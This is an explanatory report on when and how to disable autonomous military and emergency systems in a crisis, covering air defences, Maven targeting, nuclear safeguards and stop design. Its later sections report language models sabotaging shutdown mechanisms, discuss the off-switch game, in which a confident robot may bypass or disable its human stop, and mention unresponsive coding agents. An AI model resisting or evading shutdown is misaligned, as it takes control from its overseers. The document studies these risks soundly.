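# Disabling Autonomous Military and Emergency AI Systems During a Crisis

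## What these systems do and what it means to disable them

Armed forces use automated systems to detect and shoot down incoming missiles, guide drones and draw up target lists. Emergency services use related software to sort calls, suggest which ambulance to send, check camera feeds for smoke and warn people of earthquakes. Disabling such a system means ending its operation or use, whether the cause is an operator, a senior officer, the supplier, a government, an enemy or a fault. In a crisis, it can be dangerous either to disable a system or to leave it running. For example, switching off a malfunctioning air defence battery can prevent it from shooting down a friendly aircraft, but also leaves it unable to stop a missile.

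People loosely call all of these systems AI, but many run on fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago, such as firing when radar shows an object moving at a certain speed on a certain course. Others use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples instead of following written rules. The difference matters because much of the evidence about switching systems off comes from the older, rule-based kind.

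### Four families of system

The oldest family of these systems is automatic point defence, which uses guns or missiles to protect a ship, base or town against incoming attacks. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, first went aboard an American warship in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has killed the target, all by itself. The crew chooses the gun's setting beforehand and stops it if something looks wrong. The crew of Patriot, an American missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles, can choose either to approve each shot or to let the system fire unless they intervene. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

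All three are essentially rule-based automation, built on radar tracks and ballistics. Newer designs are harder to classify. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) cites it as an example of a fielded autonomous weapon, though automatic aiming does not establish whether a person or the machine decides to fire.

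Militaries used air defences very heavily in the wars with Iran. The US Army alone shot down more than 1,400 Iranian missiles and drones in the 12-Day War of June 2025 and Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that began on 28 February 2026, according to TWZ's *Army downed more than 1400 Iranian missiles and drones in Epic Fury*. Crews often fire several interceptors at one target, so they use up interceptors faster than they shoot down targets.

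It is harder to establish how well the defences work. In JNS's *Steinitz* (2026), Yuval Steinitz, who chairs the company that makes Iron Dome, claimed a success rate close to 99 per cent for 40,000 rockets launched from Lebanon and Gaza. Abushamala (2026), in *Israel faced ‘unprecedented, sustained’ bombardment during Iran war, official says*, cites an Israeli television report of an army investigation, which found that nearly half of about 3,700 rockets fired in four hours on 7 October 2023 got through without interception. Part of the gap may come from counting, since neither report explains how it treats rockets that Iron Dome deliberately ignores. The maker's figure is also an average over years, which makes it a poor guide to performance in a crisis.

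The second family is drones and munitions with onboard target recognition, which use modern AI. Typically, a human pilot finds the target over a video link, and software trained on images takes over for the final approach. This lets some drones keep flying after jamming has cut the link. In other designs, a person only chooses an area and launches the weapon.

Drones of all kinds cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from autumn 2026. That figure does not show how many of the drones recognised targets for themselves. Reports of attacks with no operator link still cover only individual incidents. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two from summer 2026. In one, ten Ukrainian drones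 reportedly lost communications, then found and killed Russian soldiers. In the other, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Both accounts need some caution because the first comes from a drone developer and the second is inferred from wreckage.

These drones are different from the large general-purpose ("frontier") models behind chatbots. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put a frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

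Those models do appear in the third family, decision support, in which the system provides information or proposes a target and people carry out the strike. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it works. The system puts feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on a single map; in 2024 the American headquarters for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and people check the labels. A user then selects a target, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all on the same screen.

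Language models sit on top of this. An analyst can ask them questions in ordinary English, request possible courses of action, or have them look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026 the model used for this was Anthropic's Claude. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Those are one person's round numbers, but if they are roughly right, losing the language model would slow targeting a great deal while most of Maven would still work.

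Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports Palantir's position that humans select and approve the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, told reporters, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to Arab News. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds, and that pace makes the promise hard to keep. Many teams shared the work, so the average doesn't show how long any particular check took, but this kind of pace encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

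*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials also say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Some 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August. CSIS extrapolates a total of roughly 80,000 users from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and a claim by Palantir, the supplier, that the number doubles every six months. Sources who spoke to DefenseScoop for *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) were more reserved, noting that the Pentagon has disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments.

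Emergency services use a looser collection of tools. Call-triage software prompts the call-taker with questions and assigns a priority. Dispatch software suggests the nearest suitable crew, and a dispatcher confirms or changes the choice. Much of this software is rule-based and decades old, although newer products use machine learning to transcribe and translate calls. Wildfire cameras depend on machine learning to detect smoke, and a person usually checks the image before anyone sends a fire engine. Hospital software uses fixed scores or learned models to estimate a patient's risk of conditions such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a nurse or doctor decides how to respond.

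Unlike the other emergency systems, earthquake warning runs without human approval because there is no time for it. Sensors detect the first, faster waves, a computer estimates the coming shaking, and phones sound an alarm within seconds. The methods are mostly conventional signal processing. A single count of users across all emergency tools would not be meaningful, because losing sepsis alerts on a hospital ward is a very different problem from losing a city's dispatch system.

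### The basic terms

Military writers usually classify weapons by the role a person plays. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three common phrases, human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, to the categories in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The table broadens those phrases to also cover an ambulance service or a hospital, and adds the other terms needed to discuss disabling these systems.

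| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. | A dispatcher confirms the ambulance that the software suggests. |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. | A ship's gun fires at a missile while a sailor stands by to halt it. |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it. | A drone without a radio link picks out a vehicle and hits it. |
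| Override | A person replaces or cancels one decision of a system that otherwise keeps running. | A dispatcher sends a different crew and leaves the software on. |
| Disable | Someone or something ends a system's operation or its use. | A hospital turns off its sepsis alerts. |
| Standby | The system has power but will not act until someone changes its setting. | A gun's radar is warm, but the gun cannot fire until the crew selects automatic. |
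| Safe state | The system can enter this condition and stay there without causing unacceptable harm. | A survey drone lands in an empty field. |
| Fallback | People, procedures or simpler equipment take over the function. | Call-takers write addresses on cards and radio the crews. |

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert on as a confirmed attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov overrode one output but left the system running, so Soviet commanders still had early warning the next day. Shutting it down would have stopped the false alarm but also left them without that warning.

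Whether a human is in the loop is a separate question from whether a human can stop the system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch. That operator is in the loop but may have no way to call the missile back after launch. A gun like Phalanx selects its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the directive, yet its crew can intervene throughout.

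The term "safe state" can also mislead, because switching a system off is not always safe. If a weapon stops firing while under attack, people can die as a result. The Pentagon asks designers to minimise the consequences of failure, but adds that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

These terms are not settled. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" almost interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when a force deploys the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. On that view, Maven would fall under the same rules as a drone, whereas the 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.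 A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

### Six ways to lose a system

The same dead screen can have very different causes. The entries below are typical values, and exceptions exist for each.

| What ends the system | Warning time | Getting it back | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | None for anyone else; the operator picks the moment | Seconds or minutes, if the equipment is sound | The operator's unit and the people it protects |
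| Commander | Minutes to days | A new order, once it reaches every unit | Units and civilians who had no say |
| Supplier | None to months, depending on the contract | The supplier's consent, or a replacement product | The user, and people who depend on the user |
| Government order | Days to months | A court ruling or a change of policy | Agencies that must rebuild, and the supplier |
| Enemy action | None, at a time of the enemy's choosing | The end of jamming, or repair and resupply | The defenders, immediately |
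| Fault | Usually none | Whenever someone finds and fixes the cause | Whoever needs the system at that moment |

Operators have the most reversible option because they can turn a weapon's functions off and on again, and the Pentagon's directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to do so. Commanders can withdraw part of a defence through orders and policies, without anyone switching a system off. In Israel, the air defence force chooses which interceptor to fire under a policy that the Air Force commander sets, and that policy depends partly on how many interceptors remain. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* describes a night in March 2026 when crews used David's Sling, a medium-range system, against ballistic missiles that the more expensive Arrow 3 ordinarily intercepts. The interceptions failed, and dozens of people who had no part in choosing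 the interceptor were wounded. The Air Force denied any systemic failure and noted that David's Sling had stopped the same type of missile before, so the choice of interceptor may not have decided the outcome.

The directive uses "failure" for both enemy action and faults, covering human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain. That grouping makes sense for engineers, but for anyone planning a fallback it hides the main difference between the two, which is timing. A coding error may surface when little is happening, while an enemy waits until losing the system would do the most harm.

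An enemy can also disable a defence without damaging it, by making it run out of ammunition. That reportedly happened on 7 October 2023, when Israel's interceptor batteries were empty within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reported that Iranian strikes on the Gulf states had used up at least 2,400 interceptors by the end of March 2026, close to those countries' known pre-war stocks. After the fighting resumed, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put American stocks at under 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD, a longer-range system.

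Suppliers and governments tend to give users more notice than they would get if a radio link were jammed, but their decisions affect every user at once. In early 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude, after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. When one ship's gun breaks, the guns on other ships still work, but an order to stop using a shared model leaves no user with a working copy to lend.

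### What dependence consists of

The harm from any of these losses depends on what people can do without the system. "Dependence" here refers to three separate problems, and an organisation can have one without the others.

The most obvious reason to use these systems is that some tasks involve more speed or volume than people can handle. Phalanx has an effective range of about 2,000 metres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in roughly seven seconds. No amount of training or staffing lets a crew detect, judge, aim and fire by hand in that time. Volume is a less absolute limit. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In Ukraine, AI goes through more than 50,000 front-line video streams a month, a former deputy defence minister told the BBC. People could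 watch some of that footage, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan, though drones there sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the recordings.

The two limits therefore lead to different losses. A fleet without Maven can still strike targets, though fewer and more slowly, and it may be able to wait, whereas a ship without point defence has no slower way to shoot down an incoming missile. Both cases are called "machine speed", but it is a mistake to apply conclusions about one to the other.

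The second problem is that the organisation no longer has the staff or skills to do the work without the system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS quotes this figure from an earlier assessment. It compares an exercise with a real war, so the true saving is probably smaller. Even a tenth of that saving would be hard to reverse during a crisis, because the people needed would have other jobs or would never have joined.

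Old procedures disappear along with the posts. The Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. The Army is preparing a standardised eight-hour course for Maven's operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, and the software automates tasks that soldiers used to do on older command-post systems. Someone who learns the job this way never learns the manual method, which is a different problem from the fading of practised skills that psychologists measure in experiments. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, thinks keeping old methods is the bigger danger. At a conference covered in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), he called the way the department has always done things "the most risky course of action". He may be right about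 peacetime efficiency and about most days of a war, but staff need the old method when the new one stops working.

The third problem, which can outlast the other two, is that no alternative has permission to run. Stanley said that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, and that getting from a call for proposals to permission to operate on the Pentagon's networks "could be 18 months". His office is trying to shorten that process. NATO's version of Maven completed its own process in June 2026, when it received full security accreditation for classified networks (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

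The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude, the first frontier model on classified networks and the only one behind Maven's language tools, even though Palantir says its software works with many language models, which may well be technically true. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he couldn't simply turn on a few other models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though when CSIS wrote it was still unclear which of them, if any, would run inside Maven. The lack of a substitute is the easiest of the three problems to solve in advance, since an organisation can certify a second system before it needs one, rather than during the crisis after the first has gone.

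## When stopping a system is the safer choice

A certified substitute reduces the harm from stopping a system, but somebody still has to decide when to stop it, usually without knowing whether it is faulty. That person might switch off a system that works or leave on one that doesn't. The people who design and command nuclear weapons have faced a similar pair of errors since the 1940s.

### The always/never problem

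The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon explode when the president orders it to and not for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Lewis and Tertrais explain in *Pressing the Button* (2019) that a state that insists on "always" may have to accept a greater risk that somebody uses a weapon without authority.

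Making a weapon less likely to fire by accident can also make it less likely to fire when ordered. Suppose a lock between the firing signal and the explosive has a 1 in 100 chance of opening when it shouldn't and the same chance of sticking when it should open. With two such locks in a row, a stray signal gets through only once in 10,000, provided the locks fail independently, but a genuine order fails almost twice in 100 because either lock can block it. If the locks sit side by side, so that opening either one is enough, a stray signal gets through almost twice in 100 and a genuine order fails once in 10,000. Using three locks and requiring any two to open reduces both errors to about 3 in 10,000, but the extra equipment adds cost and weight.

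The firing system in each American warhead has two independent "stronglinks" in series, switches that respond only to a unique pattern of electrical pulses. A person has to enter one pattern, and the other often comes from a sensor that recognises the weapon's expected flight path. Warheads also contain "weaklinks", parts that are necessary for a detonation but break in a fire or crash before the stronglinks fail. Before it receives its arming signals, a warhead must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding over a lifetime of normal handling, and less than one in a million in any credible accident. Disabling the weapon by breaking a weaklink is the right outcome in a burning aircraft, but it leaves the weapon unusable if someone needs it an hour later.

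Safeguards against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons can also block authorised use. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes permissive action links, which prevent arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code. These stop a rogue crew, but they would also stop a loyal crew that had lost contact with whoever held the code. Under the two-person rule, which nearly all nuclear states claim to follow in some form, one officer cannot act alone, so one officer's refusal or death can hold up a lawful order.

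In practice, the armed forces often put more weight on ensuring that nuclear weapons would always work when ordered than on ensuring that they would never be used by accident or without authorisation. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who thought that control of the most destructive American weapons had leaned "much more strongly toward always". Minuteman missiles, for example, had no locking codes until 1977. In the 1980s the Navy rejected a less sensitive explosive for a submarine warhead because the extra weight would have reduced each missile's range or the number of warheads it could carry.

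Burr also recounts that Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory visited a West German airbase in late 1960 and found German pilots virtually in control of American bombs. Agnew advised the young American sentry to shoot at the bombs if the pilots ran for their aircraft without permission. The sentry had no purpose-built way to disable the bombs and could only have used a gun.

Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Scott Sagan, a historian of nuclear accidents, as saying that commanders had been "asked to do the impossible". Sagan thought they had done worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

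The nuclear case applies only partly. Keeping a nuclear weapon locked by default makes sense because an accidental explosion is so much worse than a failure to fire, and because the weapon isn't needed on almost every day. Shutting down a ship's gun during an attack or an ambulance dispatch system does harm immediately. The closer parallel is a president who has just received warning of a missile attack. Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes two disastrous mistakes that president could make: failing to respond to a real attack, or responding to a false warning by launching missiles that nobody can recall. Time pressure makes both more likely, as does believing that the only choices are to launch at once or do nothing.

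### How sure to be before stopping

A short calculation can give a rule for weighing the two errors. Let *m* be the probability that the system is faulty, and *H* the harm it does if it is faulty and stays on. *B* is the system's benefit over the fallback if it is sound. *T* is the harm caused by switching over, such as the calls a dispatch room loses while it changes to paper cards.

Count the fallback as zero. Leaving the system on is then worth *B* if it is sound and −*H* if it is faulty, so on average it is worth (1 − *m*)*B* − *mH*. Stopping is worth −*T* either way. Stopping is better when −*T* is the larger of the two, and rearranging gives the threshold:

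Stop if *m* > (*B* + *T*) / (*H* + *B*)

The table applies this to three invented cases. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

| Situation | H | B | T | Stop if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dependence | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Heavy dependence | 50 | 100 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Practised fallback | 50 | 20 | 2 | 0.31 |

The more an organisation depends on a system, the more certain it needs to be of a fault before stopping it. A lightly dependent organisation should stop its system when the chance of a fault reaches 20 per cent. A heavily dependent one should keep running even a system that is probably faulty until that chance reaches 73 per cent, because its fallback is so poor that the system is still the better option.

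In the third case, training people reduces *B*, the gap between the machine and whatever replaces it, without any change to the machine. Practice also makes the switch-over less disruptive. Together, these effects lower the threshold from 73 to 31 per cent, so the crew can act on much weaker evidence.

At the other extreme, if switching over would do more harm than the fault (*T* greater than *H*), the threshold rises above 1, and no amount of evidence justifies stopping. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes organisations in roughly this position. They keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, but find it harder and harder to do so because they have no workable alternative.

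Nobody can measure *m* directly, and a single alarm can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one system in 100 is faulty, and an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of faulty systems but also for 5 per cent of sound ones. After one alarm, the chance of a fault is only about 15 per cent, because sound systems are so much more common, and that is too low to justify stopping in any of the three cases. A second alarm of the same quality, with independent errors, raises the chance to about 77 per cent, which is enough for all three. All three crews therefore need the second check, which takes time, before they stop.

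The rule also assumes a system can only be on or off, but many systems have a setting in between. A Patriot crew, for example, can make the system wait for approval before each shot. In the heavily dependent case, suppose (again with invented numbers) that this setting keeps 80 of the 100 units of benefit and cuts the harm from a fault from 50 units to 10, and that switching to it loses 1 unit. Requiring approval is then better than leaving the system fully automatic once the chance of a fault passes 35 per cent, and better than switching it off until the chance reaches about 99 per cent. The crew can therefore step in at 35 per cent instead of waiting for 73 per cent.

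A harder objection is that the formula puts every harm on one scale, so enough intercepted missiles can outweigh an airliner shot down by mistake. Many commanders, and most courts, would reject that trade-off. They can give the airliner a very large *H*, which lowers the threshold, but then the answer depends almost entirely on a number that somebody chose. The formula is most useful for showing whether the threshold rises or falls when a fallback improves or switching over causes less harm.

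### The time budget

A correct decision to stop a system is useless if it comes too late. Someone has to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out before the harm occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki add a step for understanding the problem, but note that an automatic limit can halt a system on a warning sign alone, before anyone has worked out the cause.

A ship can have very little time to respond to a sea-skimming missile, because the missile flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it until late. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At just under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and Phalanx can hit it only in the last seven seconds or so. At twice the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 40 seconds, and Phalanx can hit it only in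 the last three seconds or so.

Suppose the gun is tracking the wrong object. A good crew might take three seconds to notice, five to decide and one to press the control. Those nine seconds fit into a minute and a half, but not into seven seconds. If the error appears only once the target is in range, the crew has no time to intervene, and the outcome depends on the setting somebody chose earlier. For point defence, people therefore have to apply the stopping threshold before the attack, when they choose between automatic fire and standby and decide which warning signs should halt the gun.

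The time needed to start the fallback also matters, because it has to be ready before the next emergency arrives. If a ward loses its sepsis alerts, nurses can be checking patients within minutes. A dispatch room that needs 15 minutes to set up paper cards will miss calls in the meantime, and the formula includes those calls in *T*.

People may not stop a system even when they have enough time. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around for another try when the approach is unstable. They have the time, the means and a clear instruction to do so, but they go around in only about 3 per cent of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Experimenters have also measured how often human overseers of other systems make mistakes.

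### When a machine gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can choose whether to let a person stop it. When considering an action, the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It might have to decide whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft that is probably hostile but could be friendly. Compared with doing nothing, firing might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Firing at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who always judges correctly, it fires only when firing is the right choice, so waiting is worth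 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is better because the person's decision provides information the robot lacked.

The gain from waiting for a person's approval shrinks as that person makes more mistakes. If the person errs at a rate *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which is 4.6 at a 10 per cent error rate and 1.8 at 30 per cent. Above about 43 per cent, the robot would do better to switch itself off than to wait.

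A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes from the person overseeing it. If the chance that the action is good rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 7, and waiting for a person who errs at rate *e* is worth 9 − 11*e*. Once the person errs more than about 18 per cent of the time, the robot does better to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. A troubling military equivalent is a weapon that is confident in its target and built to discount a tired operator's decisions.

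For a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve, with average μ and spread σ, they derive a general formula for the gain from waiting:

Gain = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval tracks the action's true value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

A machine has more reason to ask when it is in real doubt than when it has a strong opinion either way. But designers should not simply make every machine very unsure of itself, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in tests that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

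Several of the model's assumptions fit a crisis badly. In the model, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, but an exhausted crew may err when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and the bell curve for the robot's beliefs, calling both typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of beliefs and human error. In the original game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

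The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. If the delay reduces the payoff by *c*, waiting in the first example is worth 6 − 14*e* − *c*. If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, a reduction of more than 3.2 outweighs the gain from waiting. With a missile seven seconds away, the loss could easily be that large.

Phalanx's designers can use the model's reasoning to decide which shots should wait for a person, although the model doesn't describe Phalanx directly because Phalanx has no beliefs about what its crew wants. Waiting makes the most sense when the system's assessment is uncertain, the operator has information the system lacks, and there is time for the operator to respond.

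### Four kinds of stop, and tight coupling

How hard it is to stop a system depends on what else is connected to it. Perez compares an escalator, a process plant (such as a refinery), a railway and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. The last column of the table extends the comparison to military and emergency systems.

| Kind of stop | Why it is hard | Closest military or emergency case |
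|---|---|---|
| Escalator | People fail to press the button, or press it without need | A ship's gun on a quiet day; sepsis alerts on a ward |
| Process plant | An abrupt halt can itself release the danger | The same gun during an attack; a dispatch room with calls in progress |
| Railway | Stopping one train changes what is safe for the others | Air defence batteries that cover for one another |
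| AI agents | Several parties each control one part, and the system may work against the stop | Language-model agents that act through military networks |

Even an escalator can need an emergency stop. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit worker stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

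In a refinery, pressing a stop button at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, so trained staff and automatic systems shut the plant down in a set order. Stopping a train also takes coordination. When passengers pull the alarm on a modern London train between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop. In 2013, after smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. Nobody had told them that the alarm had worked as intended.

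The 2013 Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec is a warning to emergency services that switching off a machine can remove a safeguard. A crew had left an oil train on a slope, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and put out the fire. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the crash killed 47 people.

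The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation of such disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984), based on two properties of a system. In a *complex* system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. When a system has both properties, small failures combine before anyone understands them, and Perrow considered occasional serious accidents unavoidable. He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when problems are unforeseen, but in a tightly coupled system everyone needs to follow a prescribed response at once.

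Sagan's nuclear history supports Perrow up to a point. Sagan blamed the accidents and near misses on the limits of any organisation rather than on incompetence. But the safety record was better than he would have expected, so we can infer little about how often such accidents happen from the claim that they are unavoidable. Perrow's categories help identify dangerous connections, but they don't provide the value of *m* for a particular battery on a particular night.

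How tightly coupled a system is also depends on the moment. A crew can switch Phalanx off with little thought on a calm day, but doing so during an attack can get the ship sunk. Sepsis alerts stay loosely coupled because a nurse can examine the patient instead. Maven can usually be paused too, although a fast-moving campaign leaves less time for a pause. A dispatch room falls in between, because calls can queue for a short time but not for an hour. In an air defence network, shutting down one battery leaves a gap that its neighbours must cover, perhaps with interceptors they had planned to use elsewhere. A local crew may therefore have the best view of the fault while only a regional commander can see what a shutdown would leave exposed.

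AI agents are the least like the systems that armed forces have long experience of stopping. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time. Perez cautions that many of these tests are artificial and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. A model's output does nothing until a conventional program carries it out, so an operator can still stop the agent by revoking that program's access.

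Perez's other concern, divided control, already applies to decision-support systems such as Maven. The Pentagon, Palantir and the company that supplies the language model can each shut down part of it. Even if the Pentagon shut down all of Maven, target lists that staff had already sent to other units would remain in use until somebody recalled them.

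## How machines are built to stop, to degrade or to carry on

A machine can do harm while it is stopping, depending on what happens to its power, its unfinished work and the people who rely on it. Engineers have to plan for these effects before anyone presses the stop button. Factory machines are the simplest example of how they do this.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery*, is an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* briefly defines each.

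A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest without them. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, a controller for industrial robots, describes cutting this power in the drive units. This suits a robot arm that is about to hit someone. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has stopped, then cuts the power. A heavy spinning blade may need this kind of stop because its motor can brake it faster than friction would. A category 2 stop halts the machine under control and leaves the power on, as when a machine tool holds its position while a worker loads the next part.

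Trade sources differ slightly on which stop categories to use in an emergency. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* treats an emergency stop as category 1, while wenglor's *Stop Category* also allows category 0 but rules out category 2 whenever there is danger, probably because a motor that still has power can start again.

Under a related standard that Perez cites, a single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop, and the stop must override every other function. But Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes the stop as a "complementary protective measure", a backup to the guards and safe design that should prevent most injuries before anyone reaches for the button. By the same reasoning, a gun should not rely mainly on a sailor's stop control to prevent a wrong shot.

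The factory standard doesn't govern Phalanx, but the ship's crew has similar choices for stopping the gun. Cutting all power resembles category 0. Ceasing fire, parking the gun and then powering down resembles category 1, and standby resembles category 2. The factory rule against category 2 in an emergency makes little sense during a missile attack, when the crew may need the gun again within seconds.

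Abrupt stops can damage software too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed the hazards of AI coding agents working inside the company that develops them. If an operator kills an agent halfway through a job, it may have deleted the old data without having written the new, or it may leave shared files locked. A controlled stop avoids both problems, but if it depends on the agent's cooperation, an unresponsive agent can delay it indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a few seconds to finish in an orderly way, then kill it whether or not it has finished.

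### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe machine goes to a safe state when something breaks. On a heavy lorry, for example, air pressure holds the spring brakes off, so a burst hose lets the springs clamp them on. Many process plants use valves that move to their safe position when they lose power or a control signal. The air brakes on the train at Lac-Mégantic did the opposite and released when they lost pressure.

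Fail-safe design only works if a safe state exists. A survey drone on the ground has one, since it can sit with its motors off indefinitely. In the air, it needs enough battery and control to land safely. Designers choose in advance what the drone does if it loses its operator's signal, which is called its lost-link behaviour.

A missile defence battery has a safe state when no missiles are incoming, because its crew can switch it off without harming anyone. During an attack it has no safe state. Switching it off or putting it on standby lets the missiles through, and a faulty battery left running may shoot down a friendly aircraft. The equipment is the same in both situations, so a designer cannot establish that "off" is safe by examining the battery alone.

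Where stopping is dangerous, engineers use fail-operational design, which keeps the function going after a fault. This usually takes extra equipment. If two computers disagree, the system can detect a fault but can't tell which computer has it. With three, it can follow the two that agree. A second fault may leave no majority, so many systems use the time after the first fault to reach a safe state. For example, an aircraft with a failed computer only needs to keep flying until it can land.

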